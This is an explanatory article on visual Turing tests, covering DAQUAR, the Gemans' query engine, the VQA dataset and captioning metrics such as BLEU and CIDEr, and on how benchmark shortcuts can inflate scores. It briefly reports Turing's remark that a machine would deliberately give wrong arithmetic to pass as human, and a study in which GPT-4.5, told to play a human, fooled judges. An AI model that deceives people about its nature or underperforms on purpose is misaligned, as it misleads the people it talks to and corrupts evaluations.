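# The visual Turing test as a measure of progress in AI

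## What a visual Turing test is meant to measure

A visual Turing test is meant to show whether a machine understands images as people do, usually by asking it questions about them. Computer scientists began to propose such tests in 2014. At that time, researchers mostly graded vision programs on how well they found and located objects in a photograph. The proposers wanted to test more of what a person understands from a picture, such as what the people in it are doing and why. They hoped that a machine able to answer any question about any image would be a step towards general intelligence. Today, researchers mostly use these tests on vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text.

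The name comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose own test worked differently from most of the visual tests that carry it.

### Fooling a judge and getting the answer right

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to settle and replaced it with a party game he called the imitation game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the hidden witnesses are a person and a machine, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify it. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play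 well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

The imitation game does not reward correct answers as such. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before replying 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, he later writes that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get some arithmetic wrong, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

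Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 to play a human character, participants chose it over the actual human 73% of the time. Without the character, the figure fell to 36%. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, judges leaned towards "human" when a chat partner made small typing errors or seemed not to know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets the test as increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

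In most visual Turing tests, a machine receives an image and a question, and a scorer compares its answer with a key. This is closer to a school examination than to Turing's original test, since the machine doesn't compete with a hidden person or try to deceive a judge. For example, *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman et al., 2015) presents a program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a photograph, while a human operator supplies the correct answers.

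Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, defended asking questions about pictures as an improvement on Turing's test. A human interrogator tends to read meaning into a vague reply, so a machine can get by on generic remarks, whereas a question about a particular picture forces it to give a relevant answer. Turing's paper also gives their view some support. In it, he compares the game, without its second witness, to the oral examination teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

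A few studies still use human judges, who try to tell machine answers from human ones, so they are imitation tests in the strict sense. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran such tests on tasks like captioning a photograph or naming objects in it (*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*). They found that how well a machine passed for human had almost no relation to its scores on conventional measures, so the two kinds of test can rank the same machines quite differently. Some definitions have elements of both. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre based at MIT, wants a machine to answer a large and flexible set of queries about an image "in a human-like manner" (*Vision and Language*). This definition doesn't specify how to judge a machine that answers better than people do, or makes mistakes no person would make.

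The examination also depends on human habits more than it appears to, because people decide which answers count as correct. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. The best-known collection of such questions, the VQA dataset, comes from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). Ten people answered each question, and a machine's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it. This allows for reasonable disagreement, such as whether a coat is white or tan, but if three people miscount the chairs in a room and give the same wrong number, that number also earns full marks. The test therefore rewards agreement with people. Unlike in the imitation game, though, nobody is trying to identify the machine, and it has no reason to hide its abilities.

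The phrase "visual Turing test" also refers to tests in which people judge whether an image is real or synthetic. Shan, Adams and colleagues (2013) used it this way for computer renderings of places in *The Visual Turing Test for Scene Reconstruction*, and medical researchers use it for artificial scans. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, six radiologists told real X-rays from synthetic ones with a mean accuracy of 67.4% in one round and 69.9% in another. These studies measure how convincing an image is, not whether a machine understands images.

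### Why pictures and questions together

The argument for questioning machines about images is that one short answer can require many abilities. *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) gives the example "Which hand of the teacher is on her chin?" To answer, a system has to find a person in the picture, work out that this person may be a teacher, recognise that she is a woman, locate her chin, tell left from right, and connect "her" to "the teacher". A program that only labels objects could find the person and perhaps the chin.

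Agrawal and colleagues made the same case with everyday questions. Answering "How many bikes are there?" requires finding objects and counting them. "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" requires telling apart things that look alike, and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" requires that and some knowledge of food. To answer "Is this person expecting company?" a system would need common sense about why people lay tables. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a task that drew on several branches of AI and that a computer could mark automatically, and questions with short answers met both requirements. Captioning, the obvious alternative, seemed to them to meet neither, because a system could produce a reasonable caption from a rough idea of the scene and statistics about which words follow which, and no one had a reliable automatic way to mark the result.

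Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, wrote that many scientists working on vision and language saw their tasks mainly as steps toward a visual Turing test. To pass one, they said, a machine must show a robust understanding of language and connect words to the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them.

But the argument has a gap, which causes much of the later trouble. A person who answers the question about the teacher's hand probably goes through something like the steps that Malinowski and Fritz list, but a machine does not necessarily have to. Because there are only two hands to choose from, a program that always answers "right" will be correct some of the time without having found a teacher, a chin or a hand.

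### What a score can mean

A single photograph can introduce the terms researchers use when they argue about what a visual Turing test measures. Suppose it shows a pizza on a table, cut into eight slices, and the question is "How many slices of pizza are there?", which someone wrote for the VQA dataset.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The pizza photograph, its question and the accepted answer "8" would make one item. The VQA dataset has more than 760,000 questions.

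A benchmark score means little without a comparison. The *human baseline* is the score people get on the same benchmark under stated conditions. If 95 out of 100 people look at the pizza and answer eight, the baseline for that item is 95%. If the same people see the photograph for only a tenth of a second, or are paid to hurry through five hundred photographs in a sitting, the baseline will drop, and a machine that has not improved may then be "above human level".

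The *chance level* is the score that random guessing would earn. For "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", with yes and no as the options, it is 50%. Agrawal and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version of their test with 18 options per question, where a random guess would match the most common right answer about one time in eighteen. But almost any guesser can do better than that without looking at the image. The 18 options always include the ten most popular answers in the whole collection, among them "yes", "white" and "red", and anyone who knows that "how many" calls for a number can rule those out. If seven numbers are left, the chance of picking "8" rises from one in eighteen to one in seven.

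For that reason researchers also report a *blind baseline*, the score a system gets when it sees the question but not the image. Asked how many slices a pizza has, a blind program might correctly answer "8" because pizzas often come in eight slices. Kafle and colleagues reviewed several years of such experiments and reported that blind programs reached relatively high accuracy on visual question answering.

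A *shortcut* is a regularity in the test data that lets a program answer correctly without the ability being tested. If most of the pizzas in a benchmark have eight slices, a program can say "8" every time and usually be right without learning to count. A shortcut that lies in the wording of the questions and their usual answers is called a language prior. Kafle and colleagues give the example of questions that begin "Is there a", to which a program may learn to say yes whatever the picture shows. Shortcuts can also lie in the image. If pizzas in delivery boxes have eight slices and pizzas on plates have six, a program might learn to look for the box instead of counting. The blind baseline would miss this shortcut, so a low blind score doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

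*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. If that data included a web page with the pizza photograph, its question and its answer, the model may be able to produce "8" from memory. The worry applies to language models in general. Dolan says it is one reason Jones and Bergen went back to live conversation, since high scores on a fixed benchmark may reflect memorised training data. Agrawal and colleagues guarded against a related danger, programs tuned too closely to the public part of a test, by holding back one set of questions and not publishing the results on it. A method that does much better on the public set than on the held-back set prompts an investigation.

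A visual Turing test is meant to measure *grounding*, which means basing an answer on what is in the image. A system has grounded its answer to the pizza question if it got "8" from the slices in the photograph. One way to check is to swap in a nearly identical photograph with six slices and see whether the answer changes to "6".

It is not obvious where legitimate knowledge ends and a shortcut begins. Malinowski and Fritz discuss the question "Which object on the table is used for cutting?", which a person could answer "knife" or "scissors" without seeing the image, with a good chance of being right. They regard this as common sense that a good system ought to use, since it narrows the search before the system examines the image. Agrawal and colleagues instead told their question writers to ask only questions that *require* the image. Both positions are reasonable. People rely on expectations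 when they look at things, so a machine without them would be a poor model of human sight. But a machine could score highly on a test full of questions like the one about cutting without using the image, and no one could tell this from the score.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this difficulty well before there were computers. In the first years of the twentieth century, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions about addition, fractions and the date by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts examined the horse in 1904 and found no trickery, and von Osten was sincere.

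The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner did not know it, and he also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst found that people who knew the answer unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner relaxed. He was impressively good at reading people but could not do arithmetic.

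Clever Hans gave correct answers, but observers were wrong about how the horse reached them. Visual question answering invites the same mistake by design. Malinowski and Fritz considered it a strength of their proposal that it judges systems only on their answers and does not constrain their internal workings. They wrote that a system has to solve grounding as a sub-task but will not be evaluated on it. This let builders try any method and spared testers from annotating every object in every scene. It also meant that a system could skip grounding without penalty if it still found the answer.

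Turing's defence against parroting was sustained questioning. A student who has merely memorised a sonnet can recite it, but will eventually stumble if an examiner keeps asking questions, such as whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". Similar reasoning supports the belief that a large and varied enough set of questions about images must eventually defeat any shortcut. Kafle and colleagues thought a rigorous evaluation should also test each ability separately, so that a system's makers can see whether it is "right for the right reasons". The case of Hans supports this view. Von Osten questioned the horse for several years on a wide range of subjects, but this did not expose its reliance on visual cues, because the questioner always knew the answer and stood where Hans could see.

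## 2014 and 2015: the first proposals for a visual Turing test

In 2014 Mateusz Malinowski and Mario Fritz, computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, published a collection of questions about photographs, along with a program that tried to answer them. In March 2015 a team from Brown University and Johns Hopkins University described a device that generates questions about a street scene for a vision program to answer. Both groups called their work a visual Turing test. Malinowski and Fritz let people ask whatever they liked in ordinary English, so they had to find a way to mark the answers. The American team gave up ordinary language in order to get questions that nobody could answer by guessing.

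### DAQUAR

Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, called their collection DAQUAR, short for "dataset for question answering on real-world images". They built it on 1,449 photographs of rooms from an older research collection, NYU-Depth V2, which also included depth-sensor measurements of how far away things were and a label for every pixel, drawn from 894 categories of object. Five people at the institute wrote 12,468 questions with answers, about nine per photograph. An answer had to be a number, a basic colour, an object from the 894 categories, or a set of these, but the questions had no such limits. Malinowski and Fritz left the writers' mistakes in because they thought a program should be able to cope with human errors.

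The questions people wrote were far beyond the vision programs of the day. Malinowski and Fritz counted 573 different nouns in them, treating singular and plural forms as one, while the best programs could tell apart at most 37 kinds of object in these photographs. The average question had 10.5 words and the longest had 30. A poster from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics shows how much the writers took for granted. One writer answered "How many drawers are there?" with eight, having inferred the eighth drawer from its surroundings. Another asked about the object "on the counter in the corner" (a microwave), which is easy for anyone who can see where the corner of the room is. The writers also used words like "left" without saying whether they meant the viewer's left or the object's.

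*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, called DAQUAR the first major dataset of its kind but too small to train and evaluate more complex models. The survey added that the dataset's indoor scenes limited what people could ask, and that clutter and extreme lighting made many of the questions hard. Malinowski and Fritz noticed that their question writers tended to ask about a few prominent objects. "Table" and "chair" appeared more than 400 times in the answers.

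### Marking an answer that is nearly right

If the answer key has "carton" and the program answers "box", exact matching gives no marks, the same as for "elephant". Malinowski and Fritz therefore designed a softer score called WUPS. It uses an existing measure of how close two words are in a taxonomy, a tree of word meanings in which "carton" and "box" sit on neighbouring branches. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and "carton" and "box" get 0.94, as do "curtain" and "blinds".

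The measure gives high scores to some words that have little in common, such as 0.82 for "stove" and "fire extinguisher". Malinowski and Fritz found that only pairs scoring about 0.9 or above were precise enough to count as the same answer, so they set a threshold there and cut any lower score to a tenth of its value. This reduces the score for "stove" and "fire extinguisher" to 0.082.

Answers can be sets, so the score must also deal with programs that list too much or too little. If A is the set of words in the program's answer, T the set in the human answer and μ the closeness of two words after the cut, the score for one question is

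min { ∏ₐ maxₜ μ(a, t) , ∏ₜ maxₐ μ(a, t) }

where a runs over A and t over T. The first product takes each word the program gave, finds its closest match in the human answer, and multiplies the results. The second does the same starting from the human words. The score is the smaller of the two. Say the human answer is "curtain, lamp" and the program answers "blinds". The first product is 0.94, since "blinds" has a close match. In the second, "curtain" again gets 0.94 but "lamp" has nothing near it. If its closeness to "blinds" were 0.7, the cut would reduce that to 0.07, and the product would be about 0.07. The program gets almost nothing for naming one object out of two. A program that named every object it knew would do badly on the first product.

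### What the first program scored

Malinowski and Fritz also built a program to take their test. An existing vision algorithm first divided each photograph into regions and assigned them to 37 object categories. From the regions and the depth data, the program compiled a list of facts about each object, such as that it was a table, that it was brown, and which block of space it occupied. It defined spatial relations by arithmetic on those blocks, so one object was left of another if its average horizontal position was smaller. A language component turned the question into a logical query over the facts. It learnt to do this only from pairs of questions and answers, without being shown the correct queries.

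The vision algorithm was often wrong, and the paper's main technical idea was to take its uncertainty into account. If three regions each have a 40% probability of being a chair and a 60% probability of being a table, a program that uses the most likely label for each region will label all three as tables and answer "zero" to "How many chairs are there?" If the labels are independent, the chance that there are no chairs is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance of exactly one chair is about 43%, so "one" is the better answer. The paper's program approximated this calculation by sampling 25 possible versions of the scene according to the label probabilities, answering the question for each, and combining the results.

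Malinowski and Fritz first tried questions generated from templates, such as "How many gray cabinets are in image1?" The program got just under 60% right when people had labelled the objects, but only 11.25% when the vision algorithm did the labelling. Sampling many versions of the scene raised that only slightly, to 13.75%. Poor vision was clearly the main limit on accuracy for these simple questions.

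Language also limited the program's performance when people wrote the questions. On the full set, with all 894 categories, it got 7.86% of answers exactly right using labels made by people, which meant it did not have to recognize anything in the images itself. Always giving the most popular answer would have scored 4.4%, and people scored 50.20%. On a smaller version with 37 categories and 25 test photographs, the program scored 12.73% using automatic labels and many sampled scenes, while people scored 60.27%.

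How close the program came to people depends heavily on the threshold. On the small version, exact matching put the program at about a fifth of the human score. With the threshold at zero, where "stove" earns 0.82 for "fire extinguisher", the program got 51.47 and people got 78.96, which puts it at about two thirds of the human score. Malinowski and Fritz published the scores across the whole range of thresholds, so readers can see how much of the program's apparent ability comes from the marking. They also asked people to compare answers from different versions of the program. People least preferred the version that relied on a single automatic reading of the scene, which also had the lowest accuracy of the versions compared. This is some evidence that the automatic score tracked human judgement.

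The first program to take this kind of test was already being rewarded for right answers reached in the wrong way, which is the worry raised by Clever Hans. The paper notes that the program's language component sometimes got the right answer from a wrong query and, because it learnt only from answers, then learnt the wrong association. For example, a program might count the tables when asked about chairs and still be right because there were two of each. Its makers could spot the problem because they could read the queries. That became harder with neural networks, which do not produce a readable query. The institute's *Visual Turing Challenge* page shows that Malinowski and Fritz soon moved to neural networks themselves.

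### When people disagree

A human baseline of 50% is odd for a test of human-like understanding. The people who set this baseline had not written the questions, and half the time their answers differed from the answer key.

The 2016 survey links the low human score to clutter and bad lighting, which kept people from seeing well enough to answer, whereas Malinowski and Fritz thought the questions were ambiguous. People called the same object a "night stand", a "stool" or a "cabinet", named colours differently, and disagreed about which side of an object was its left.

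The human scores under WUPS, which gives credit for near-synonyms, offer a partial check. If most disagreements had been between words like "curtain" and "blinds", people's scores should have risen sharply under WUPS. They rose only from 50.20 to 50.82 on the full set and from 60.27 to 61.04 on the small one, so most of the mismatches were bigger than that. They could be different counts, lists with an item missing, or different ideas of which object the question was about. Either explanation fits these mismatches, and each is probably right for some of the questions.

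Malinowski and Fritz argued that if people cannot agree on an answer, programs should be marked against what they called social consensus rather than a single "true" answer. They began collecting several human answers to each question and proposed two ways of using them. The Interpretation Metric compares the program's answer with each human answer and keeps the best score, so agreeing with one person is enough. The Consensus Metric averages the scores over all the people, so popular answers score higher.

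Suppose five people name the object beside a bed. Four say "night stand" and one says "cabinet". With exact matching, a program that answers "cabinet" scores 100 under the Interpretation Metric and 20 under the Consensus Metric, while one that answers "night stand" scores 100 and 80.

Both rules have a drawback. Under the Interpretation Metric, a wrong answer counts as correct if one careless annotator gave it, and this gets more likely as the number of annotators grows. Under the Consensus Metric, nobody can get full marks on a question when the annotators disagree. The best possible score in the example is 80, so comparing a program's score with 100 would be misleading. The VQA dataset's three-out-of-ten rule falls between the two.

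Differences in training data also made scores hard to compare. Malinowski and Fritz noted that programs often improve a great deal when they learn from extra data outside the benchmark. They suggested two contests, one that bans outside data and one that allows it. The first would test how well a program generalises from a small and difficult set of examples. A model trained on much of the public internet could enter only the contest that allows outside data.

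### Questions or descriptions

The other obvious way to test whether a program understands a picture is to have it describe the picture. Malinowski and Fritz preferred questions because a narrow range of answers is easier to mark, and the makers of the VQA dataset preferred them for much the same reason. Malinowski and Fritz had aimed their argument about vague replies at Turing's conversational test, but it also applies to descriptions. "A living room with some furniture" is true of a great many rooms, yet a generous reader may take it as a sign that the program has understood this one. The reader has much less room to be generous when marking an answer to "How many drawers are there?"

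But a question also gives the program information about the scene. Someone who asks about the object on the counter in the corner has told the program that there is a counter in the corner with something on it. A program describing the scene would have to find this out itself and decide that it was worth mentioning. Answering questions is therefore a better test of whether a program can find things when prompted than of whether it notices them unprompted.

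*Are You Talking to a Machine?* (2015) also tested a program with questions about pictures, but left the verdict to human judges. Twelve judges each saw images with a question and a single answer, and decided whether a person or a machine had answered. The 3,000 answers came from people, from a neural network called mQA, and from a copy of mQA that never received the image. Judges attributed 64.7% of mQA's answers to a human. The copy without images did very badly, though some of its answers passed as human because some questions offered a choice of answers, as "Is the bus red or blue?" would, and a lucky guess could be right. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, which Turing relied on in his game to catch a player that repeated answers without understanding them.

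### The query engine

Donald Geman of Johns Hopkins, his brother Stuart Geman of Brown, Neil Hallonquist and Laurent Younes were dissatisfied with the object-detection benchmarks of the time. Donald Geman told Vice's *Eye, Robot* that the bar was too low. Stuart Geman said in the announcement from Brown University (2015) that researchers "teach to the test", and that it might be wise to set a test just out of reach of current systems. People can tell a story about a photograph, and the Gemans wanted a test that came closer to measuring this ability.

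Their test is a program, the query engine, that generates yes-or-no questions about a photograph of a city street. Its fixed vocabulary covers types of object (mainly people and vehicles), the attributes each type can have, and relationships between two objects. A person may be female, a child, wearing a hat or carrying something, while a vehicle may be parked or moving, or have one or two tyres visible. Two people may, for example, be talking or walking together, and one object may be closer to the camera than another or partly hide it. The questions can also refer to rectangular regions, which come in a few set sizes starting at a sixteenth of the picture.

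From this vocabulary it builds four types of question.

| Type | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the region contains at least one such object that the questions have not yet singled out | Is there a person in the left half of the picture? |
| Uniqueness | Whether it contains exactly one | Is there exactly one person wearing a hat in the left half? |
| Attribute | Whether an object already singled out has some property | Is person 1 carrying something? |
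| Relationship | Whether two such objects stand in some relation | Are person 1 and person 2 talking? |

Uniqueness questions are the most important, because the engine has to single out a person before it can ask what that person is doing. If three people are standing in the left half of the picture, the answer to "Is there exactly one person in the left half?" is no, and the engine has to specify a smaller region or an attribute. Once the answer is yes, the engine gives the object a label, such as "person 1" or "vehicle 3", and uses that label from then on. Existence questions mostly lead up to uniqueness questions.

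The order of questions follows from this. The engine singles out an object, tries to locate it more exactly within the region where it was first found, generates questions about its attributes and then about its relations to objects already labelled, and moves on to another object. Where there is a choice, it selects questions with fewer attributes. Geman and colleagues called the result a story line. A run might establish that there is one person on the right, that she is carrying something, that there is one vehicle behind her, that it is parked, and that she is partly hiding it from view. The engine supplies this story, however. The program under test only has to answer yes or no to each question, and could answer every one correctly without being able to combine the answers into a story.

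A human operator first answers each question correctly or rejects it as ambiguous, in which case the engine proposes another. Brown University's example of an ambiguous question is whether someone is carrying something when another object hides most of the person's body. The vision program then answers the questions one at a time, and receives the correct answer to each before it gets the next. An early mistake therefore does not spoil the rest of the test. A program that misses person 1 at the start is told that there is a person 1, and can still show whether it can tell what she is doing.

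Geman and colleagues avoided human disagreement by excluding ambiguous questions, whereas Malinowski and Fritz kept them and looked for a fair way to mark the answers. With the query engine, one person decides which questions are clear and what their answers are. This gives an unambiguous answer key, but the test leaves out cases where reasonable people see different things.

### Keeping the answers unpredictable

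Because the program is told the correct answers as it goes along, it collects a lot of information without looking at the image. If it has learnt that person 1 is crossing the street, it can safely say no when asked whether person 1 is standing still. Donald Geman told The Brown Daily Herald (*Brothers explore future of visual Turing tests*, 2015) that it was vital that the correct answers not give clues to later ones.

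The engine prevents this with statistics from a few thousand street photographs that people had labelled in advance with objects, attributes and relationships. Call the questions asked so far and their correct answers the history, H. For each question it might ask next, the engine estimates the probability of a yes:

P(yes | H) ≈ (labelled images that fit H and where the answer is yes) ÷ (labelled images that fit H)

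It then measures how far this is from an even chance,

ρ = | P(yes | H) − ½ |

and keeps the question only if ρ is close to zero. From the questions that remain it picks at random, subject to the preferences about order.

Suppose the history so far establishes that there is exactly one person in the left half of the picture, and 200 of the labelled photographs fit that description. One candidate question is whether there is exactly one vehicle in the right half. The answer is yes for 104 of the 200 photographs, so P is 0.52, ρ is 0.02, and the engine keeps the question. Another candidate is whether there is any vehicle in the picture. The answer is yes for 190 of the 200, so P is 0.95, ρ is 0.45, and the engine drops the question.

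A program that cannot see the photograph would be right 95% of the time on the dropped question by saying yes, but only 52% of the time on the question the engine kept. If every question were exactly even, a blind program facing 100 of them would get about 50 right, and would reach 65 or more fewer than one time in five hundred. Real questions are only roughly even, and how much a guesser can gain depends on how far from one half the engine lets the probability of a yes be. With a tolerance of 0.15, a program that had memorised all the statistics and always chose the likelier answer could expect to score at most 65%, and only if every question lay at the edge of the tolerance. The way the engine chooses questions therefore keeps the blind baseline low by design.

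Random selection also makes the test hard to memorize. The engine can produce a different series of questions for the same photograph each time, so there is no fixed list of questions and answers to leak.

The rule does not, however, prevent shortcuts based on the photographs themselves. If people standing close together in street scenes are usually talking, a program could answer "Are person 1 and person 2 talking?" by measuring the distance between them. The engine would still accept the question if half of all the pairs in the labelled photographs were talking. To catch this, the labelled data would need pairs of people who stand close together without talking, and the test would have to include questions about them.

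### What the engine could not ask

The most serious practical limit comes from the unpredictability rule itself. Each unpredictable question has the answer yes for about half of the remaining labelled photographs, so either answer rules out about half. Twenty such answers would be enough to distinguish about a million photographs, but there aren't that many labelled photographs. Starting with 2,560, one answer leaves about 1,280 that fit the history, and five leave about 80. For questions that look for new objects, the engine needs at least 80 fitting images to use its estimate, so with a collection of that size it would have to stop after a handful of questions. Donald Geman told The Brown Daily Herald that after a certain number of questions, very few samples are left from which to estimate a new one.

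Geman and colleagues avoided this problem by having the engine ignore parts of the history. When it estimates whether a new object is present, it ignores the attributes and relationships of earlier objects, and much of the information about regions that do not overlap with the one in question. For attributes, it counts labelled objects instead of whole images. To estimate whether a woman who is carrying something is also crossing the street, it uses all the labelled women and can ignore attributes that are unrelated to crossing. For instance, it treats sex as roughly independent of whether someone is crossing a street.

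These shortcuts in the estimate make long series of questions possible, but they rest on assumptions that can fail. For example, a street with several people on the left is probably busy, so it probably has people on the right too. An engine that treats the two sides as independent will rate yes and no as equally likely answers to some questions when they aren't, and a program that had learnt how crowds behave could guess those answers at better than chance.

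The rule also tends to filter out questions about unusual things, which most need looking at because nobody would have guessed them. If 5% of the people in the labelled photographs are children, "Is person 1 a child?" has a predictable answer, so the engine drops it unless something in the history has made a child more likely. But a person who saw a photograph of a small child alone in traffic would mention the child first. A test made up of open questions from people avoids this problem but has no protection against guessing.

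The other limits were deliberate, or at least easy to see. The questions come in a fixed form that a computer can read without interpretation, so the program needs no natural language and the test is, as Geman and colleagues put it, "only about vision". It therefore does not measure whether a program can work out what someone means by "the object on the counter in the corner". The vocabulary is also fixed, and the engine cannot ask about anything outside it. The first version covered only city streets, and extending it to kitchens or football matches would mean choosing a new vocabulary and labelling thousands more photographs. Finally, a person has to answer or reject the questions one by one for every test photograph. Donald Geman accepted this because the test needed true answers to questions that vision programs could not answer.

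Geman and colleagues showed that it was possible to generate such questions, but they did not report how well any vision system answered them. James Hays, a computer scientist who had no part in the work, told The Brown Daily Herald that this was the most immediate question. Donald Geman hoped that other researchers would take up the challenge "even though they may fail miserably". The test therefore offered no comparison between programs and people, whereas DAQUAR, despite its ambiguities, had come with scores for both.

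*A Restricted Visual Turing Test for Deep Scene and Event Understanding* (2015) adopted a similar structure of connected questions and applied it to video from several cameras with overlapping views, so that a program has to follow people from one camera to another. In the same month, December 2015, Hardesty (2015) used the phrase differently in *Computer system passes "visual Turing test"*, a report on an MIT experiment with unfamiliar written characters that did not involve answering questions about scenes. The VQA dataset, which also appeared in 2015, returned to questions in ordinary English on a far larger scale than DAQUAR, and had no rule to keep the answers unpredictable.

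## 2015 to 2020: image captioning programs outscore people

When the VQA dataset appeared in 2015, many researchers were already using image captioning, the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture, to measure how well a machine combined vision with language. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) recounts an early version of this task from 1966, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told a student to connect a camera to a computer and have the machine describe what it saw. Captioning was easy to explain to the public, and it seemed demanding because a program had to find the objects in a picture, work out what they were doing and how they related to each other, and describe all this in fluent English.

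Early captioning programs mostly joined separate parts, such as object detectors and sentence templates. By 2015 several groups had replaced these with neural networks that learnt the whole task from examples. The examples came largely from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how paid online workers wrote five captions for each photograph. Each caption had to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave out unimportant details.

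### Counting shared words

Captions are hard to mark, which is why DAQUAR and the VQA dataset used questions instead. Captioning researchers marked a program's caption by measuring how much it overlapped with captions people had written for the same picture, known as reference captions. One such score, BLEU, came from machine translation. It counts how many of a caption's words, and runs of two, three or four words, also occur in the references. A repeated word counts no more times than it occurs in the reference that uses it most.

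Suppose a photograph shows an old man in an apron cutting up a lemon, and five people have described it:

- A man is standing at a counter
- A man preparing food in a kitchen
- A man standing in a kitchen cutting fruit
- A cook cuts a lemon on a board
- A man in an apron cutting some fruit

A version of BLEU that stops at pairs of words is

BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the caption's single words that occur in the references, p₂ is the same share for pairs, and b is a penalty for captions that are too short. Neither of the two captions below is short enough to incur it.

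| Caption | Words found | Pairs found | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is standing in a kitchen | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| An elderly chef slices a lemon with a small knife | 4 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.21 |

The bland caption gets a perfect score without mentioning what the man is doing. On BLEU-4, the usual version, which also counts runs of three and four words, the bland caption scores 0.80 and the precise one scores 0.

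Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a score that gives more weight to informative words. CIDEr multiplies the frequency of a word or run of words in a caption by

log (number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain it)

This factor is about 1.4 for "man" if the word occurs in the references for 10,000 of 40,000 images, and about 6 for "lemon" if it occurs in the references for 100. CIDEr then measures how similar the caption's weighted words are to those of each reference and averages the results. The bland caption still scores higher in the kitchen example. Only one person in five wrote "lemon", so the precise caption scores almost nothing against the other four references, and its unmatched rare words, such as "elderly", lower its similarity to all five.

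Vedantam and colleagues deliberately favoured common descriptions because they wanted to measure how close a sentence came to what most people would say. They noted that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." One person shown a picture of a cow wrote "A cow is standing in a field", and another wrote "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". It is reasonable to give the plainer sentence a higher score, but the method does not distinguish a caption that is unusual because it is whimsical from one that is unusual because its writer looked closely.

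Uncertainty about what an image shows also favours bland captions. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program deciding whether to mention a car's colour. Adding "red" improves the caption if the car is red, but if the car is blue, it makes the caption worse than leaving the colour out.

### The 2015 COCO challenge

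In spring 2015 the organisers of COCO held a captioning competition. They kept the reference captions for the test photographs private and limited each team to five submissions. For a human baseline, they collected one more caption for each test photograph and scored it against the references as if a program had written it. Human judges then assessed captions from the 15 most promising programs and the human captions.

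Google's program came first on the automatic scores and tied for first with one of Microsoft's in the judges' assessment. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), the Google team's account of the competition, reports both sets of results.

| Measure | Google's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Captions that judges rated equal to or better than a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% |
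| Captions that judges took for human | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Average correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Average amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

Seven programs outscored people on CIDEr, but the judges clearly preferred the human captions. Even people fell well short of 100% with the judges, who took about a third of the human captions for machine-written ones. Google's program got less than half the human figure on both of the judges' percentages.

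The human rank also depended on the automatic score. When the organisers used 40 reference captions per picture instead of five, people ranked 13th out of 16 on BLEU-4, 6th on CIDEr, and 3rd on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms.

Vinyals and colleagues still had reason to use the automatic scores, because they found that a program with a better score was generally a better program. The scores therefore helped them choose between versions of their own system. But a measure that works for comparing similar programs can be bad for comparing programs with people, partly because the programs' makers can tune their work to it, while the people who wrote captions had only been asked to describe a picture. Vinyals and colleagues tried several settings for how many unfinished sentences their program should keep in play as it wrote, and chose the one with the highest CIDEr score. This raised the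 score more than any other single change.

### Borrowed captions

Before that change, about 80% of the captions Google's program produced matched a caption in its training data word for word, compared with about 60% afterwards. This raised the question of how much a program needed to write captions of its own.

Devlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a program that captioned new photographs by reusing captions from its training data. It searched the 82,783 training photographs for the most similar ones, using a neural network trained to recognise what pictures contain. The version that scored best on the CIDEr metric pooled the 400 captions of the 80 nearest matches. After setting aside outliers, it chose the caption most like the others.

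On the COCO test photographs, each with five reference captions, the borrowed captions did better than those from most of the systems that had learnt to write their own.

| Source of the captions | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trained system | 0.912 | 0.291 |
| Borrowed captions | 0.886 | 0.279 |
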